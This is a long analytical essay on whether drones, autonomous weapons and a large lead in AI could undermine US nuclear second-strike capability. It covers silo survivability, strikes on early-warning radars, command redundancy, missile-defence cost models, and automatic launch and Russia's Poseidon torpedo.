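Small autonomous weapons almost certainly cannot disable enough US missile silos to matter, because silos can withstand nearby nuclear explosions and the United States has hundreds of them. The nuclear command system is more exposed. Conventional drones have already damaged an early-warning radar in Russia and probably another in Qatar. But US forces can receive orders by several routes, and an attacker would find it very hard to block them all. The more likely danger is that an attack on part of the system would look like the start of a disarming strike.

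### Why drones are poor weapons against silos

A silo is an underground concrete shaft with a heavy lid. The lid, concrete and surrounding earth protect the missile from blast, heat and debris, and its mounting absorbs some of the shock when the ground moves. To destroy the missile, an attacker has to explode a powerful nuclear warhead very close to it, and may need more than one.

A small conventional drone cannot match a nuclear warhead's effect on a silo, even with a perfect hit. A 300-kiloton warhead releases as much energy as 300 million kilograms of TNT. A drone carrying 50 kilograms of explosive, far more than the drones in Operation Spiderweb could lift, would release about one six-millionth as much. Precision can make up for a small charge against a parked bomber full of fuel, but not against a structure built to survive a nuclear attack.

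The number of silos is a second obstacle. The Heritage Foundation counts 450, about 50 more than the number of missiles that officials gave in August 2026. An attacker who could not tell which silos were empty would have to attack them all. Even if someone built a drone that could disable a silo, it would have to work almost every time:

| Chance of disabling each of 400 missiles | Missiles expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
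|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | practically zero |
| 99% | 4 | about 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | about 67% |

These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently. To be 95 percent sure of leaving no missiles, the attacker would need about a 99.99 percent chance of success against each one.

The drones would also have to strike at nearly the same time. ICBM crews can launch within minutes of an order, so an attack that took an hour would give the president time to launch the remaining missiles. Sending ten drones to each of 450 silos would take 4,500 drones, spread across several states, while Spiderweb used 117.

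Nuclear missiles can destroy silos, but if Russia aimed two warheads at each of the 450 US silos, it would use 900, or about half of its deployed strategic warheads.

#### What officials do worry about

Drones could still interfere with the people and equipment above ground. The War Department's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Conducts Multicommand Counter-UAS Qualification* (2026) reports that in May 2026 airmen from an Air Force missile wing practised shooting at balloons hung from small drones. The department said the training prepared them for threats to "critical assets, personnel and the intercontinental ballistic missile mission".

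A drone that watched or harassed guards and maintenance crews could weaken security and delay repairs. If this went on long enough, fewer missiles might be ready to fire. But the drone would not disable missiles already on alert, so it would be of little use to an attacker planning a disarming strike.

Defences against small drones are improving from a low base. The head of Northern Command told senators that the military now defeats about a quarter of the drones it detects over its bases, up from almost none a year earlier, TWZ reports. He said he paid particular attention to strategic bases. The figure excludes undetected drones and does not show how many of the detected ones were hostile.

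### How an order reaches a weapon

The nuclear command system must meet two competing requirements. It must ensure that US forces can always carry out a valid presidential order, and that they never use a nuclear weapon without one. Hays (2026) calls this the "always/never rule" in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists.

Because of the second half of the rule, retaliation takes more than a surviving weapon. The crew also needs an authenticated order, unless the country has set up some form of automatic launch or given the crew authority in advance. Electronic locks on some weapons prevent unauthorised use.

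Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists five functions of nuclear command:

- monitoring the situation, including warning of an attack
- planning how nuclear forces could respond
- helping the president confer with advisers and decide
- directing forces to carry out, or stop, an attack
- managing the forces, which includes assigning, training and maintaining them

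Warning, decision and transmission matter most in the first minutes of an attack. The United States uses a mixture of ground, air and space systems for each:

| Stage | Ground | Air | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | early-warning radars | airborne sensors | satellites that detect the heat of a launch |
| Decision | command centres, some of them hardened | E-4B command aircraft | satellite links between leaders |
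| Transmission | radio links | E-6B relay aircraft | protected communications satellites |

The whole system is much larger than this. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, writes that the Air Force alone owns over 100, and that many other military networks feed information into them.

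Small drones threaten the ground layer most directly. They cannot reach satellites, and they would struggle to catch a large aircraft in flight. But satellites need ground terminals, and aircraft need runways and fuel, so damage on the ground can weaken the other layers too.

Underground command centres are about as well protected from small drones as silos are, though Hays notes that modern earth-penetrating munitions pose new challenges for them. Radars are far more exposed. Tom Karako of CSIS told ABC News that a radar cannot work if it is encased in concrete, because it has to send and receive radio waves.

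### Drones have already hit warning radars

#### Russia, 2024

Ukraine attacked two of Russia's strategic early-warning stations with drones in late May 2024. One was at Armavir, east of Crimea, and the other at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Russia uses these stations to detect ballistic missiles early enough to launch on warning.

*Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of Armavir's two radars. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) reports that ground photographs appeared to show severe damage to both radar buildings, and that even limited damage can put such a radar out of action for a long time. At Orsk, satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

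The strikes reduced some of Russia's radar coverage to its south. According to RFE/RL, the Armavir radars have a range of about 6,000 km and cover the Balkans, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf. But the shortest route for US ICBMs is over the Arctic, which Russia watches with other radars. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, judged that the strikes probably had little effect on the performance of the whole warning system, because parts of it overlap.

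The overlap also helps operators check whether an alarm is real. The War Zone raised the concern that losing it in some areas would make false alarms harder to rule out. As of August 2026, it was not publicly known whether the Armavir radars were working again. Russia also has early-warning satellites, but outside observers' estimates of how many still function range from one to four.

#### The Persian Gulf, 2026

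Iran attacked American and allied radars when war began at the end of February 2026. *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (Beaule, Charalambous and Inal, 2026) used satellite images and verified videos to count at least ten radar sites hit by drones or missiles in the first weeks. One was a large US-made early-warning radar that Qatar had bought in a deal reportedly worth $1.1 billion. Iran said it had hit the Qatari site with a missile, but according to assessments reported by Ynetnews, the weapon was probably an attack drone.

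On the first day of the war, an Iranian drone struck the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain, and satellite images later showed damage to large satellite communications terminals there, according to Military Times (2026).

Most of the radars in the ABC News analysis support regional missile defence rather than warn of an attack on the United States. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, said that losing one of the smaller radars would leave the defenders only "partially blinded", because they could combine data from others. The effect of radar damage on the fighting is hard to measure. The share of Iranian missiles and drones getting past the United Arab Emirates' defences jumped from about 5 percent to 25 percent on 10 March, but two of the country's radars had been visibly damaged on the first day of the war, more than a week earlier. If that damage caused the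 jump, its effect was delayed.

#### Did autonomy matter?

None of these accounts describes a drone that chose its own target. A radar station does not move, so an attacker can enter its location before launch and has little need for a weapon that can search. Autonomy could make the final approach more resistant to jamming, as it could at a bomber base, but cheap pre-programmed drones already pose much of the threat.

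The strikes on Russia and in the Gulf were also much slower than a disarming strike would have to be. Ukraine attacked the two Russian radar stations several days apart, and Iran had weeks to carry out its strikes. An attacker who wanted to prevent US retaliation would have to disable the warning, decision and transmission stages before anyone could switch to a backup.

A US Strategic Command official said the command was looking for ways to protect the nuclear command system from every kind of threat, and specifically mentioned drones, according to DroneXL. A second official said the command was considering both policy and equipment. DroneXL notes that neither official named a programme or legal power that the command wanted, and suspects that the command has no working solution yet.

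### How much would backups help?

#### Two kinds of sensor

The United States tries to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radars. Hays traces the importance of this rule partly to two false alarms that led US nuclear forces to raise their alert level. In 1979 a training tape made US warning computers report a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip did the same.

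Suppose satellites and radars each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, independently. Both would raise one on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. If drones destroyed the radars and leaders had to rely on the satellites alone, they could expect a false alarm about every 2.7 years.

The real rates are secret and probably much lower, but the comparison shows that an attacker could give the president less reason to trust the satellites even if they could still detect a missile launch. The president might then wait too long to respond to a real attack or react to one that was not happening.

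#### Several routes for the order

Orders to US nuclear forces can go by ground radio, satellite or aircraft. The E-6B aircraft can trail a long wire antenna to send very-low-frequency signals to submerged submarines. It can also send launch commands to ICBMs if the control centres on the ground stop working.

If the routes fail independently, the chance that an order gets through is:

**chance of receiving the order = 1 − (chance that every route fails)**

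If a launch order can travel by four routes, each with a 50 percent chance of working after an attack, it gets through about 94 percent of the time. If drones destroy two of the four routes, this falls to 75 percent. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, the expected number of warheads arriving would fall by a fifth, from about 539 to 431.

If the routes share a weakness, the formula overstates the chance that the order gets through. Hays warns that replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems could bring more speed and resilience, but also new openings for cyberattack. If one fault had a 20 percent chance of stopping all four routes, the order would get through at most 80 percent of the time, however reliable each route was otherwise.

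#### Plans for losing a command post

Because the president alone can authorise nuclear use, an attacker might try to kill the president or destroy the command posts before an order goes out. The United States has prepared for this since the early Cold War. From the 1960s, the Air Force's Looking Glass programme kept a command aircraft in the air at all times. Its successor, the E-6B, carries a senior officer who can direct nuclear operations if the ground command centres are lost. The procedures for passing on authority are classified.

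Evacuation procedures may matter as much as the aircraft. In the late 1970s, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, held surprise evacuation exercises at the White House. Hays writes that they revealed serious weaknesses in the plans for getting leaders out. Drones launched nearby would give even less warning than the Soviet missiles those plans were meant for.

Satellite images let an adversary count radars and aircraft, but they don't show who could give an order after the main command posts were lost, or how quickly. This uncertainty probably helps deterrence, as in Wu's account of China's early missiles.

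#### Uncrewed relays

Autonomous aircraft could also make the command system harder to destroy. Today's airborne links depend on a few large, conspicuous aircraft. Hays describes proposals to spread the work across a wider network, which might include smaller crewed aircraft, uncrewed aircraft and more satellites.

Uncrewed relays could stay airborne longer than crewed ones and could be numerous enough that losing a few would not matter. If 20 relays each had an independent 30 percent chance of surviving, six would survive on average, and the chance of losing all 20 would be less than 0.1 percent. But a software flaw or a jammer could stop the whole fleet from relaying messages at once.

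Small drones are also a poor substitute for the E-6B's link to submarines, which needs a very long antenna and a powerful transmitter. They would be more useful for relaying signals between command posts, other aircraft and ICBM fields. Every relay would have to pass on genuine orders without letting an intruder insert a false one, so the "never" half of the rule would be harder to meet as the network grew.

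The Air Force is replacing the E-4B with a new large aircraft, so the present design, which relies on a few large aircraft, will last for some time. Hays cites a 2008 review, led by former defense secretary James Schlesinger, that warned against leaving gaps in coverage when changing the system. An unfinished network of drones could be less reliable than the few aircraft it replaced.

### When one system serves both conventional and nuclear forces

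Most parts of the US nuclear command system also support conventional operations. Saltini and colleagues call this the "entanglement problem". A radar or satellite terminal used in a conventional war is an obvious target in that war, but the same equipment might be needed to detect a nuclear attack or order retaliation.

#### Two ways to read the Armavir strike

A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that the Russian stations monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. This is at least possible for the station at Armavir. Acton thinks its radar could probably detect some of the US-supplied ATACMS ballistic missiles that Ukraine was firing, though only over a small part of the war zone. He thinks the benefit to Ukraine of disabling it was modest, since those missiles were already getting past Russian defences. The explanation fits Orsk less well, because that station is too far away and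 faces the wrong way to help Russia's operations in Ukraine.

Moscow could have seen the operation against its warning radars as preparation for a US disarming strike. The United States might destroy such radars before a strike, and Russian leaders already suspected Washington of directing Ukrainian attacks. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, publicly speculated that the Americans had known about the operation or even directed it. Liang also reports that a Russian deputy foreign minister warned of an "asymmetrical response", and that US officials told Ukraine they were concerned.

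Russia's doctrine at the time allowed it to use nuclear weapons after an attack on sites that its nuclear forces needed in order to respond. Acton advised taking this threat "seriously rather than literally". He thought a nuclear response unlikely, but said Russia might issue more threats or raise its forces' alert level to discourage further attacks. He was more worried that leaders who had lost confidence in their warning system might launch on a false alarm.

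Russia did not use nuclear weapons then or after Spiderweb. But in both cases, the attacker was a non-nuclear country that could not have followed up with a disarming strike. Russian leaders would have had more reason to fear the same damage if US forces had caused it during a direct war.

The United States has made a similar threat. Acton notes that the first Trump administration said it might use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on US early-warning systems. The United States did not do so when Iran damaged the radar in Qatar in 2026, but Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the radar was a regional one that Qatar had bought.

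#### Why shared systems are dangerous

Suppose that during a conventional war, US leaders think there is a 1 percent chance that the enemy is about to attempt a disarming strike. An enemy with that plan would certainly attack a particular radar first. How alarming the loss of the radar should be depends on how often an enemy fighting only a conventional war would attack it too:

| Type of radar | Chance that an enemy fighting only a conventional war attacks it | Chance that an attack on it is the start of a disarming strike |
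|---|---|---|
| Shared by conventional and nuclear forces | 20% | about 5% |
| Used only for nuclear warning | 1% | about 50% |

An attack on the shared radar is weaker evidence of a disarming strike, because the enemy had another reason for it. But with these made-up numbers, such an attack is also about ten times as likely. A 5 percent chance of an imminent nuclear attack would still frighten US leaders, and they would have to assess the threat without one of their radars.

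Separating the systems would therefore make accidental alarms rarer but make any attack on the nuclear system look much more deliberate. It would also be expensive, because many of the 200 or so component systems do both jobs.

Autonomous weapons could make it harder to tell whether an attack on a nuclear warning system was deliberate. A radar-hunting weapon like the Harpy may be able to identify a radar but not its purpose. If its operators set it to attack any radar in a certain area, it might hit one that was part of a nuclear warning system, and they might not find out until later. Their government could truthfully say that nobody had chosen that target, but the country that lost the radar would have little reason to believe it.

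## Could a large lead in AI and mass-produced autonomous systems overturn the balance?

A large AI lead could weaken US second-strike capability, but a disarming strike would probably become a reasonable bet only if the lead lasted for years and the United States responded badly. The argument that this could happen depends on AI making sensors, vehicles and interceptors cheap enough to build in enormous numbers. In 2026 AI advanced very quickly in software and mathematics, but the prices of some interceptors and rocket launches rose.

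### The case that it could

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept disarming strikes out of reach. Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country far ahead in AI could then afford several huge military projects at once, while its rival still paid the old prices.

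By his account, a successful attacker must do six things at the same time:

1. prevent the other side from launching on warning
2. find and destroy its missile submarines
3. find and destroy its mobile launchers
4. destroy all its silos
5. intercept any missiles that survive
6. overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons

An attacker of the United States would not have to deal with mobile land-based launchers, because the US has none. Pimpale expects AI to help an attacker most in finding submarines, intercepting missiles and weakening the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Radar and laser satellites would search for submarines, and underwater drones would track them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop the missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands and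 so make leaders more willing to attack.

Missile defence is central to the argument because it makes the other tasks easier. An attacker with no defences has to destroy every US submarine, but an attacker that could reliably stop 70 warheads could still succeed if it missed one submarine.

An AI lead would threaten the United States only if China held it. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the essay, Pimpale puts the United States about seven months ahead but says this could easily reverse. He doesn't expect Russia to compete, because it has no significant AI industry.

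### Cost-exchange ratios

Analysts of missile defence have long compared what each side must spend to keep up with the other:

**cost-exchange ratio = cost of stopping one more missile ÷ cost of adding one more missile**

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost is 10, so the side building interceptors runs out of money first. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.1 and stopping a missile would be much cheaper than building one.

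That example cuts the price a hundredfold, though, while Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold, which would bring the ratio only to 1. The example also assumes one interceptor per missile. If each missile carries four warheads and each warhead travels with five convincing decoys, the defender must stop 24 objects per missile. Firing two $100,000 interceptors at each object costs $4.8 million, so the ratio is 4.8 even after the hundredfold fall.

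Now that New START has expired, the United States can load stored warheads onto missiles it already has, so it might not need to buy new ones. Adding warheads this way costs far less than building more missiles.

#### Would AI make hardware ten times cheaper?

Pimpale bases his forecast partly on the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. Most of the spending in these categories paid for desk work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went to building and launching rockets.

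If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies' costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. To make the rockets ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching them by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

Pimpale thinks much of that cost could fall too, since it includes engineers' time and the price of bought-in parts. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, mostly for design and testing, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. But some of that testing is physical, and AI can't speed up a vibration test or a test flight much. In a longer essay, Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit the pace of research, and that mass production may depend on practical knowledge that AI lacks.

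### Why missile defence has to be autonomous

The best time to stop a missile is while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. This boost phase lasts only three to five minutes, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Ground-based interceptors are usually too far away to reach the missile in time, so the United States is considering interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence.

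Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, model how many interceptors a country would need. They allow 15, 30 or 45 seconds between the missile's launch and the firing of an interceptor. In that time, the system has to detect the launch, identify the missile and where it is going, and assign an interceptor. They write that 15 seconds would leave "functionally no decision time".

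A person could switch such a system on during a crisis but could not approve each shot, so it would be an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Stein and colleagues warn that it might attack a peaceful space launch or a research rocket by mistake.

#### What a minute of human judgment would cost

Satellites in low orbit are constantly moving, so at any moment most of them are too far away to help. A simplified version of the model is:

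**interceptors needed = missiles × Earth's surface area ÷ area one interceptor can cover**

Each interceptor covers a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time left before the missile burns out. If a missile burns for 180 seconds, the release takes 30 seconds and the interceptor flies at 4 km per second, the radius is 600 km and the circle covers about 1.1 million square kilometres. The Earth's surface is about 450 times that area, so stopping one missile takes about 450 interceptors.

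Suppose China had such a system and one US submarine survived a first strike with 20 missiles. I​f it fired them all at nearly the same time, China would need this many interceptors in orbit:

| Time before an interceptor fires | Missiles burn for 180 seconds | Missiles burn for 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 7,500 | 28,000 |
| 30 seconds | 9,000 | 41,000 |
| 90 seconds, with a minute for human approval | 25,000 | 2 million |

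Giving a person one minute to approve the shot would nearly triple the number of interceptors needed against the slower missile and make the system unworkable against the faster one.

The numbers in the table are based on one interceptor per missile, with no failures. They are too high if the submarine fires more slowly. At about one missile a minute, the rate Pimpale gives, new interceptors would come into range during the salvo. But several submarines could fire from the same area, and surviving ICBMs could launch together. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, about 32 ICBMs would survive and receive their orders, already more than the 20 missiles this system could handle at once.

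The United States could also build faster-burning missiles. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that a missile burning for 100 seconds would weigh only about 5 percent more. Under these assumptions, the other side would need more than four times as many interceptors at a 30-second release time. But replacing the existing missiles would take years.

#### How much would it cost?

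The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a national missile defence like the one President Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The CBO's design needs 7,800 satellites to engage ten ICBMs launched almost simultaneously. Because drag pulls satellites out of low orbit after about five years, the United States would have to buy about 30,000 over the 20 years, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome Could Require 7,800 Space Interceptors*.

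The space interceptors account for about $730 billion of the total, or $73 billion for each missile they could engage, based on figures in Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). The head of the programme has conceded that they may be too expensive to build. Other estimates of the number of interceptors needed are higher, including the American Physical Society's estimate of up to 1,600 for a single North Korean missile, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026).

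If China's costs were similar and rose in proportion to the number of missiles, engaging the 20 missiles on one US submarine would cost about $1.5 trillion over 20 years. The tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts would reduce that to about $150 billion, or $7 billion a year. A large power could afford that, so his argument is worth taking seriously.

Pimpale's longer essay gives a far lower estimate, suggesting that AI could help a country put 100,000 interceptors into orbit for about $20 billion, or $200,000 each including launch. According to Payload, CBO assumed $22 million for the satellite alone. Stein and colleagues used $1.3 million per interceptor before launch and called even that unlikely. Pimpale's estimate therefore requires cutting CBO's price more than a hundredfold, which is much more than AI would achieve by making engineers' work free.

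### Decoys and the missiles that get through

Ground-launched interceptors can attack warheads in the middle of their flight, which may last 20 minutes. This gives people more time, but software would still have to match hundreds of interceptors to hundreds of moving objects. Space has no air to slow a light decoy, so the decoy travels alongside a heavy warhead and can look much like one. Two MIT researchers argue in Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026) that decoys make interception at this stage highly unlikely, wherever the interceptors are launched from.

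The US system has 44 ground-based interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale. Suppose an adversary had equally accurate interceptors and wanted at least a 95 percent chance of stopping every warhead. The table shows how many it would need against three sizes of US retaliation. The "with decoys" columns assume that each warhead comes with five decoys that the defence cannot tell apart from real warheads. Pimpale gives $70 million as the present US price of an interceptor and forecasts a price of about $3 million with AI.

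| Missile warheads in the US retaliation | Interceptors, no decoys | Interceptors, with decoys | Cost with decoys at $70 million each | Cost with decoys at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 (ICBMs only) | 230 | 1,400 | $97 billion | $4 billion |
| 70 (one submarine) | 700 | 4,200 | $290 billion | $13 billion |
| 448 (ICBMs and submarines in the earlier example) | 5,400 | 32,000 | $2.3 trillion | $97 billion |

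Defending against one submarine looks affordable if interceptors cost $3 million each. But each US interceptor also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, and Pimpale doubts that AI would make digging silos much cheaper. The price of an interceptor with its silo would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. He suggests keeping many interceptors at each launch site to share the expense.

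The calculation also assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. If a new kind of decoy fooled one interceptor, it would probably fool the rest, and firing ten at each target would be little better than firing one. AI might learn to recognise decoys, but it would need realistic examples. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals have strong reasons to hide such examples, and could disturb their own missile tests to mislead any AI trained on them.

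Pimpale instead suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a light decoy slightly off course but barely move a heavy warhead. US scientists studied this idea in the 1980s, but nobody has deployed it.

Experience with missile defence is discouraging. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defences over about seven decades without showing that any of them could stop even one long-range missile under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack.

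#### What Russia and China have

Russia and China have even less protection against long-range missiles than the United States. Russia has a local defence around Moscow, and China has no publicly known nationwide system, according to Pimpale. One surviving US submarine could therefore attack most Russian or Chinese cities without facing any defence designed to stop its missiles.

Both countries have instead developed ways to attack satellites. Stein and colleagues report that both have tested missiles that destroy satellites and that Russia has deployed lasers to dazzle them. They also cite a 1990 study by a US weapons laboratory, which found that attacking undefended orbital interceptors with small ground-launched weapons would cost about one-fortieth as much as building the interceptors. If China built its own constellation, the United States could use the same cost advantage against it.

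Missile defences would also not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means, such as the stealth bombers mentioned in the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. Bombers supply few of the warheads in the earlier example, but an attacker relying on a missile shield would need separate air defences against them.

### The replies

#### Physical limits

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could help an attacker with almost every task, but doubt that it could overcome the physical obstacles. Underwater vehicles are the clearest case. Pimpale writes that the difficulty of operating them autonomously is what limits them today, and AI could well solve that. But Stefanick's analysis showed that they also lack the energy to follow a submarine for a whole patrol and cannot communicate without giving themselves away. Lower costs would help an attacker build more vehicles, but each would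 still have these two problems.

The limits on lasers and radar described earlier would apply to Pimpale's satellites. He says lasers could find submarines down to 200 metres but acknowledges they need clear weather.

#### No chance to rehearse

An attacker could test each sensor and interceptor separately, even against its own submarines, but it could not rehearse the whole operation against real US forces, because that would look like the start of a nuclear war. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the same problem affects cyberattacks on the nuclear command system. The attacker would have to practise on a model of the system, which would be only as accurate as the knowledge of the attacker's spies.

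A tester needs about 300 successful trials in a row to be 95 percent confident that something fails less than 1 percent of the time, and the attacker would have none. Better AI could produce more detailed simulations, but running a simulation a million times would not correct a wrong assumption about how US crews behave.

#### The need for near-perfect success

Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to risk the country by acting on it. Chinese leaders would face the same choice if they were told that an AI system had found every US submarine. If they attacked and the system had missed one, that submarine could fire about 70 warheads at China.

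Pimpale replies that missile defence lowers the standard, because the attack only has to leave few enough missiles for the defences to stop. Some strategists would add that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. As in Clifford's example, that difference matters most to leaders who already expect a nuclear war.

Pimpale also points out that the leading country might never need to strike. If it built its new weapons openly, its rival might conclude that resistance was hopeless and give in. The rival's leaders would have to believe that the weapons would work, even though nobody had ever used them. CBO similarly wrote that Golden Dome's strategic effects "hinge on an adversary’s perception of the defense’s capability", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

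#### Time to adapt

The United States would respond if China put 100,000 interceptors into orbit. It could load more warheads onto its missiles, build better decoys, keep more submarines at sea or prepare to attack the satellites. Laura Grego, a physicist who studies missile defence, says in Inkstick's *Is Trump's Golden Dome Missile Defense System a Pipe Dream?* that there are "lots of relatively cheap ways" to get round such a system or make it obsolete.

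Pimpale expects the country with better AI to answer each countermeasure faster than its rival can devise new ones. He estimates that it could be able to carry out a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a big enough lead. But he thinks the missile defences would take three to five years to build and accepts that nobody could disguise them.

His argument seems weakest on secrecy. Winter-Levy acknowledges that software that finds submarines in existing sensor data might improve without anyone noticing. But an attacker relying on such software alone would have to find and destroy every submarine. It could risk missing one only if it had strong missile defences, and building those would give the United States years of warning.

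*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position. It treats nuclear deterrence as a way to gain time, which helps only a country that can use it to improve its own AI and nuclear forces. It concludes that a US lead would probably not be enough to disarm China, because China has its own AI industry, but might eventually be enough to disarm Russia and smaller nuclear powers. By the same logic, the United States would be among the hardest countries to disarm.

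### What has AI progress in 2026 shown?

**AI can do much of the intellectual work.** This part of Pimpale's case looks stronger than when he made it. In his longer essay, he expected AI to complete software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. Leading models already often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He also cites Anthropic's Mythos model, whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities is relevant to attacks on warning systems, though defenders can use the same skill to find and fix the flaws first.

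**Cheaper design has not yet meant cheaper weapons.** Stein and colleagues report that SpaceX raised the price of a Falcon 9 launch to $74 million in early 2026. The price of the SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched interceptor, has risen from about $27 million to nearly $30 million. These prices are only weak evidence against Pimpale, because they also reflect demand and a lack of competition, and better designs take years to reach production. But they show that hardware prices can rise even while AI is progressing rapidly.

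**The physical limits on finding submarines still apply.** AI might help invent something that overcomes them, but the tools in Pimpale's essay are mostly known technologies built more cheaply. Unlike a mathematical proof, a new battery or sonar would also need sea trials, because it has to work in salt water for months.

**No country has shown that it can keep a long lead.** In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) thinks AI is making submarines and other moving targets easier to track and destroy. But he writes that no technological advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or invent something better. Pimpale thinks the United States now leads by seven months. If China had a lead of that size instead, US engineers would have comparable AI long before China could finish a missile shield.

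Winter-Levy and Lalwani are most worried about a sudden acceleration, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. They told 80,000 Hours that this could open "windows of vulnerability" if one country's capabilities grew faster than its rivals could adapt. Even then, they expect testing, military planning and political decisions to move more slowly than the technology, so a country might still be debating whether to trust a huge advantage months after gaining it.

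## Would uncrewed nuclear weapons or automatic launch make retaliation more certain?

Uncrewed nuclear weapons and automatic launch could make retaliation more certain, but mainly for countries that might lose their leaders or most of their forces in a first strike. The United States would gain little from either because its submarines can wait at sea for an order, so a surviving official would have time to give one. Both ideas would also create new ways for a nuclear war to start or continue when nobody wanted it.

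### What machines could do that people cannot

People have long accepted that ballistic missiles have no crew. The newer idea is to make the launcher uncrewed too, so that an aircraft or submarine would patrol with nuclear weapons and nobody on board.

An uncrewed bomber could stay in the air longer than a crewed one. Horowitz and colleagues write that B-2 crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, whereas uncrewed aircraft have already stayed up for 80 hours. If refuelled in the air, an uncrewed bomber could fly for several days, until it ran low on engine oil or something broke.

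Longer flights would keep more of a bomber fleet in the air. Suppose the United States has 30 ready bombers, and each needs 48 hours of maintenance between flights. If flights last 40 hours, about 14 bombers can be in the air at once. If flights last 80 hours, the number rises to about 19, and if they last a week, to about 23.

Automatic launch addresses a different problem, the loss of the president and the command posts. If a computer could order retaliation without them, an attacker would gain less by destroying them. The table adds an automatic backup to the earlier example of a surprise attack. When the normal system fails, the backup gets the order through nine times out of ten.

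| Chance that the normal order gets through | Warheads arriving, no backup | Warheads arriving, with automatic backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 460 | 563 |
| 0.2 | 115 | 529 |

The backup increases retaliation by only about 22 percent when the normal command system is strong, but more than quadruples it when that system is weak.

### Russia's Poseidon torpedo

Russia is close to fielding Poseidon, a new kind of uncrewed nuclear weapon. It is a torpedo about 24 metres long, with a nuclear warhead and its own nuclear reactor. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) describes it as a second-strike weapon, intended to hit the enemy after the first exchange of nuclear warheads. President Putin presented it in 2018 as an answer to US missile defences, which cannot stop a weapon that arrives underwater.

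Nilsen gives its range as 10,000 km and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres. Army Recognition's *Russia may begin first sea trials of Khabarovsk nuclear submarine in 2026* adds a reported speed of 60 to 70 knots (110 to 130 km/h) and a warhead of up to two megatons. These figures are claims and estimates, not measurements.

Putin said a submarine launched a Poseidon torpedo on 28 October 2025 and that the torpedo's reactor ran for the first time. One submarine that can carry the Poseidon, the Belgorod, is in service, according to TWZ's *Russia’s New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* (2025). A second, the Khabarovsk, began sea trials in August 2026, according to Russian military blogs that Nilsen cites. Russia had planned for the Khabarovsk to enter service by 2020.

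Poseidon did not seem to be operational by late 2026. In July, Putin said that Russia was working towards putting it on combat duty. At the end of October, the head of a Russian fleet-support movement said that Poseidon's carrier submarine, the Khabarovsk, would soon join the navy, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队*, 2026).

The Khabarovsk can reportedly carry six Poseidons. If Russia completes all three planned boats of this class, they could carry 18, about 1 percent of the number of strategic warheads Russia already deploys.

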